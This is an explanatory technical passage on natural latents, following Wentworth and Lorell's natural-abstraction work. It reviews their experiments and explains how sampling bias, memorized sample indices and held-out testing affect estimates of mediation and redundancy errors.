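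In the loss used by Kleinman and colleagues, the KL divergence of the common code from its prior is an upper bound on the information in that code, but they point out that it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the common information in the data.

### Experiments by natural-abstraction researchers

Natural-abstraction researchers do not appear to have published an experiment that trains a network on the mediation and redundancy errors. Their reported numerical results on these errors use known tables or normal distributions.

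In the comments on *The Plan − 2022 Update*, which predates natural latents, Wentworth wrote that he and Jeffery Andrade had each tried to calculate natural abstractions in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that evolves by simple rules, and that this "basically did not work". He reported that calculating "local" abstractions in an image generator had worked quite well, and later explained that the generator was a small network for MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits.

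In late 2023 and early 2024, Wentworth and Lorell spent three to four months on an image editor. They tried to edit natural latents inside a standard image generator, hoping the edits would correspond to changes a person would recognize. To save time, they chose the easiest and crudest option at every step. According to *The Plan − 2024 Update*, the editor did not work very well, and they came to see the project as a major mistake because it taught them so little. The post gives no measurements. Wentworth judged the results about as good as the earlier ones on MNIST, but the goal was now much harder: for example, to move one person's head, rather than to move anything at all in a natural way. Because they took so many shortcuts, the failure is weak evidence about natural latents themselves. Several weeks of work on fluid mechanics also produced nothing notable.

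By the end of 2025 they were focusing mainly on other work. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, Wentworth describes natural latents as informative about which information a system has to pass around, but much less so about how to represent it. He considers the question of how trained networks represent the structure of their environment still wide open.

Paired images from 3dshapes would suit a first experiment with the combined loss, because the otherwise unknown constant H(X,Y) can be calculated for them. The dataset has ten colors each for the floor, wall and object, and 480 combinations of the other factors. If the two images in a pair share those other factors but vary independently in color, and all combinations are equally likely, H(X,Y) is 28.8 bits and the shared factors are an exact natural latent with 8.9 bits of entropy. The decoders would have to be extremely accurate. Each image consists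 of 12,288 color values, so a loss just 0.01 bits per value above the minimum would add about 123 bits per image to the bound on the mediation error.

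## Estimating the errors from samples

The 3dshapes pairs are unusual because we can work out their true distribution and compare a network's results with it. For most data, we have only N sampled pairs (x,y) and must estimate every error from them.

The simplest method is to draw a label λ from P(λ|x,y) for each pair, then use the observed frequencies of the combinations (x,y,λ) in the formulas in place of the probabilities. This gives a plug-in estimate. It approaches the true error as N grows, but at any finite N it is biased, meaning its average over many datasets differs from the true error.

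### Why the stochastic errors look too large

Suppose X and Y are independent. In a finite sample, some values still turn up together slightly more often than independence predicts, and others slightly less. Mutual information is never negative, so these accidents can't cancel out, and the estimate of I(X;Y) is almost always above zero. Bâ (2026), in *Bias-Corrected Estimators for Joint Entropy, Conditional Entropy, and Mutual Information*, gives the leading term of the bias as

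(|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2N) nats

The mediation error averages one such mutual information per label. A label with probability P(λ) has only about N P(λ) samples, so its own bias is larger by a factor of 1/P(λ). The average then multiplies it by P(λ), which cancels that factor. Every label therefore adds the same amount, however rare it is, and the leading bias of I(X;Y|Λ) is

|Λ| (|X| − 1)(|Y| − 1) / (2N) nats

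Xu (2026), in *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier*, proves this formula for variables in which every combination of values has positive probability.

Let X and Y each take 20 values and Λ four, with all three independent, so that every true error is zero. With 10,000 samples, the biases are

mediation: 4 × 19 × 19 / 20,000 ≈ 0.072 nats

each redundancy error: 20 × 3 × 19 / 20,000 = 0.057 nats

The total is 0.186 nats, or 0.27 bits. Repeating the experiment would not expose the problem, because the estimated mediation error varies by only about 0.003 nats between datasets. Averaging over small batches, as neural network training does, increases the bias. A batch of 1,000 samples has about ten times the bias, and averaging ten such batches does not reduce it.

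A bias of 0.27 bits is large compared with the errors that the theorems require. Lorell's theorem, with a constant of 7, improves on the constant and copy latents only if the total error is less than a seventh of the smaller of their errors, I(X;Y) and H(X|Y). For observables with 20 values, these two add up to at most log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, so the smaller is at most 2.16 bits and the threshold is at most 0.31 bits. At this sample size, a latent whose true error is above 0.04 bits would therefore usually have an estimated error above the threshold. With the earlier constant of 96, the threshold would be at most 0.023 bits, and the bias alone would be at least about twelve times that.

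For a latent chosen before anyone looked at the data, this bias makes the estimated errors too large on average. It can therefore hide a good latent, but it doesn't tend to make a bad one look good.

### Reducing the bias

Bâ corrects the estimate by subtracting the leading term. This term is a fixed number, so subtracting it adds no random variation. In the example, the corrected estimate of the mediation error is about zero, give or take 0.003 nats.

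However, correcting the bias requires knowing which combinations of values can occur. Suppose the 20 values fall into four blocks of five, X and Y are always in the same block but otherwise independent, and Λ is the block. Each value of Λ then occurs with only five values of X and five of Y, so the mediation bias is 4 × 4 × 4 / 20,000 = 0.003 nats. The redundancy estimates have no bias, because X and Y each determine Λ in every sample. Subtracting 0.072 nats here would give a negative error estimate. Because of this difference in bias, uncorrected estimates also favor latents with many impossible combinations over noisy latents in which every combination can occur.

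The correction fails when the table has too few samples per cell. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) compares four standard corrections on mutual information estimates from neural networks. In well-filled tables, subtracting the leading term changed the estimate by 0.114 bits on average, less than the variation between runs. In sparse tables, this correction subtracted as much as 6.488 bits and produced estimates as low as −3.169 bits. A negative estimate is visibly wrong because mutual information cannot be negative, but the three more elaborate corrections "fail silently".

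In a search for natural latents, we know the encoder's probabilities, so we can get better estimates by adding P(λ|x,y) to the counts instead of drawing one label per pair. In the example with three independent variables, the encoder returns the same four probabilities for every pair, so both redundancy estimates are exactly zero. The mediation estimate becomes the plug-in estimate of I(X;Y), with a bias of 361/20,000 = 0.018 nats. The total bias falls by a factor of ten without any bias correction.

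Xu uses such soft counts for a different reason, to get a smooth loss for gradient descent. The goal is to train classifiers whose predictions are independent of a sensitive attribute, such as race, given the true outcome. The penalty has the same form as the mediation error, with the prediction and the attribute as observables and the outcome as the latent. Xu trained networks with this penalty and got stable results, including on census data with 20 occupations and nine groups. This is good evidence that a plug-in mediation error can work as a training loss when the variables take few values. But Xu's data include the outcomes, while a search for natural latents also has to learn Λ.

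### Why the deterministic errors look too small

Plug-in estimates of conditional entropy have the opposite bias. By Bâ's formula, the estimate of H(Λ|X) is too low by about |X|(|Λ| − 1)/(2N) nats. The bias is only 0.003 nats in the example, but it grows with the number of values X can take.

Let Λ be a fair coin toss independent of X, so that H(Λ|X) is one bit. If every value of X occurs twice in the sample, its two tosses agree half the time, and the estimate is about half a bit. If every value occurs only once, it has just one toss, so the estimate is zero.

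This bias makes the guarantee about translation between agents look stronger than it is, because the guarantee uses deterministic redundancy errors, which the bias underestimates.

### The sample index as a latent

For images, text or precise measurements, every sampled x and every sampled y is usually unique. In that case, if Λ is the index of the pair, from 1 to N, then either x or y alone determines Λ within the sample. Λ also determines both x and y, so they are independent given Λ. The mediation error and both redundancy errors, including the deterministic ones, are therefore zero on the sample.

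The index is therefore an exact deterministic natural latent of the sample, even if X and Y are unrelated photographs. It has no meaning for a pair outside the sample.

In a sample of 10,000 pairs from 3dshapes, nearly all the images are different, so either image in a pair nearly always identifies the pair's index, which carries log₂ 10,000 = 13.3 bits. The shared factors carry 8.9 bits, so using them as the latent gives an estimated mediation error of about 4.4 bits, although the true error is zero. A search that minimizes the errors on the sample will therefore select the index over the shared factors.

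The same happens with the combined loss from the previous section. Its true minimum for these pairs is H(X,Y) = 28.8 bits. A network that has memorized 10,000 training pairs can store each pair's index, which makes the reconstruction and redundancy terms zero and the prior term 13.3 bits. A training loss below 28.8 bits would reveal the memorization, but for most data nobody knows H(X,Y).

Small tables are safer because their values repeat. If X and Y are independent with 20 equally likely values each, the maximal correlation in a sample of size N is roughly 2√19/√N, by random matrix theory. The constant latent is stable against small tilts when this is below 1/2, which requires about 300 samples. With fewer samples, an optimizer that starts close to the constant latent will tend to find a latent that looks informative in pure noise.

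### Keeping the index out

Testing on held-out pairs, the usual protection against memorization, fails if the frequencies are recounted on those pairs and their values are also unique. H(Y|X) and H(X|Y) are then both zero in the held-out sample, so every function of X and Y passes the redundancy conditions, by the earlier bound from *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*.

The trained networks must stay fixed during the test. The variational upper bounds on redundancy allow this because they hold for any fixed network r(λ|x) that predicts the latent from one observable. Suppose X and Y are unrelated and the encoder labels each new pair with the index of the training pair whose x is most similar. A network given only y can then do no better than guess, so the redundancy error can be as high as 13.3 bits per pair.

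Held-out evaluation assumes that the new pairs come from the same distribution as the training pairs and are independent of them. Neighboring frames from one video would violate independence. The evaluation also assumes that nobody used the held-out scores to choose the latent. Someone who tries a thousand latents and keeps the one that scores best on the held-out pairs needs another set of fresh pairs to measure its errors.

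Held-out data can reject a memorized latent, but training still has to find a better one. One option is to use a small or heavily regularized network as the encoder, so that it can't sort the training pairs arbitrarily. Reducing the number of labels isn't enough. With unique samples, any division of the N training pairs into four equal groups has zero redundancy error and a mediation error of log₂(N/4) bits, so a random division scores the same as a meaningful latent with four equally likely values. Limiting the encoder assumes that the natural latent is simple enough for such a network to compute. If it isn't, the search returns the best latent the network can compute, and a poor score doesn't show that no better latent exists.

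We can also smooth the conditional distributions by averaging P(λ|x) over the 16 training images most similar to a given image, instead of estimating it from that image alone. The index is different for each of the 16, so its deterministic redundancy error becomes log₂ 16 = 4 bits, while a latent that similar images share has an error close to zero.

Smoothing assumes that similar observables have similar latents, and the result depends on the measure of similarity. In 3dshapes, the floor and wall cover much of the picture, so two images with the same colors but different shapes can differ in fewer pixels than two with the same shape but different colors. If the shape is shared and the colors are private, averaging over the images with the most similar pixels would blur information about the shape, which the latent should contain.

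Sorting continuous measurements into bins is a crude form of smoothing. Very narrow bins make every sample unique again. Wide bins can lower the mediation error by hiding dependence between X and Y, or raise a redundancy error by making X less informative about Λ. *MCIR* (2026), which uses conditional mutual information to explain the predictions of machine learning models, requires users to report any binning and evaluate it as a separate choice.

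### Why lower bounds are the wrong tool

Many neural estimators of mutual information train a network to detect dependence and return a lower bound on the mutual information. An encoder trained to minimize this bound can lower it by making the dependence harder for the network to detect, without removing it. For example, suppose X and Y are random strings of bits that always have the same parity. Their mutual information is one bit, but a network that only compares individual bits would estimate the error as zero. Xu also warns that these estimators can understate dependence when the network is unsuitable or poorly trained.

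A lower bound can still refute a latent. If it shows that X and Y share at least two bits given Λ on held-out data, then Λ fails to mediate, however good the detecting network is. A low value doesn't show that Λ mediates, because the network may have missed some of the shared information.

### Three variables that mediate for one another

One way to use data without training an encoder is the search that Wentworth and Lorell suggest in *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)*, for three variables each of which mediates between the other two. It works because one of the variables can serve as the latent. If Λ = X1 and the observables are X2 and X3, the three errors are

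I(X2;X3|X1), I(X1;X3|X2) and I(X1;X2|X3)

These are the three mediation errors in the test. If all of them are small, X1 is a stochastic natural latent over X2 and X3, and by symmetry X2 and X3 are each stochastic natural latents over the other two variables.

For example, suppose a room is hot or cold with equal probability, and three sensors report which it is, each making independent errors 5 percent of the time. Any two sensors share 0.547 bits of information, but only 0.089 bits given the third. If one sensor is used as a latent for the other two, the mediation error and both redundancy errors are each 0.089 bits, for a total of 0.27 bits. The total is 0.55 bits for the constant latent and 0.45 bits for the copy latent.

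The comparison with the shared information is necessary because three unrelated variables also pass the test, with no error and nothing in common.

The test is practical mainly for variables with few values. With 10,000 samples, the bias of each error is 0.0001 nats for binary variables. For variables with 20 values, the formula gives 0.36 nats per error, and there is barely more than one sample per cell. Reducing their total bias to 0.01 nats would take about 1.1 million samples. A dataset with 100 variables contains 161,700 triples, so anyone who picks the best one should measure its errors again on new data.

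After finding such a triple, Wentworth and Lorell planned to compute the deterministic constraint linking its members, which is a value that each member nearly determines. They based this plan on their failed 2025 proof. Lorell's later theorem gives a bound of 1.9 bits for the three sensors, which is weaker than what the constant latent already achieves. In August 2025 they called the plan an immediate next project, but they do not appear to have published results from a real dataset.

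A commenter on the same post suggested extending the search to groups of variables. For each latent, the search would record the smallest groups that nearly determine it, then add the latent to the dataset as a new variable. Later searches could find higher-level latents that depend on the earlier ones. With many variables, the number of possible groups is enormous, and larger groups have more possible values, so the sampling problems get worse at each level.

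### Checking a proposed latent

The other approach, which Wentworth recommended for Llama, is to propose a latent by any method and then check it. The latent might be a direction in the network's internal activity that seems to track a text's topic, with the text's two halves as observables. If the latent comes from separate data, the sample-index problem largely disappears, because the latent wasn't fitted to the pairs used to check it.

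In the comments on *Calculating Natural Latents via Resampling*, the reader who had asked about Llama then asked whether Wentworth had in mind a statistical check, which would use many samples to test for independence, or a mechanistic one, which would use the model's internal structure. The reader thought statistical checks looked easier, but that a mechanistic one might be more robust to adversarial inputs. Wentworth replied that this was "a big open question" that they were still figuring out.

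A statistical check covers only the kinds of input that the samples represent. If a latent fails on one input in a million, 10,000 samples have only about a 1 percent chance of including such an input. Someone trying to cause the failure can choose one.

A mechanistic check can cover every input. A Bayes net, a diagram of the direct dependencies between variables, sometimes shows that all the dependence between X and Y passes through Λ. Mediation then holds exactly for any probabilities, and no samples are needed. Large language models rarely have such a simple diagram, because each layer combines information from many parts of the text. A mechanistic check would have to show that most of those connections have little effect, and Wentworth and Lorell have not published a method for doing that.
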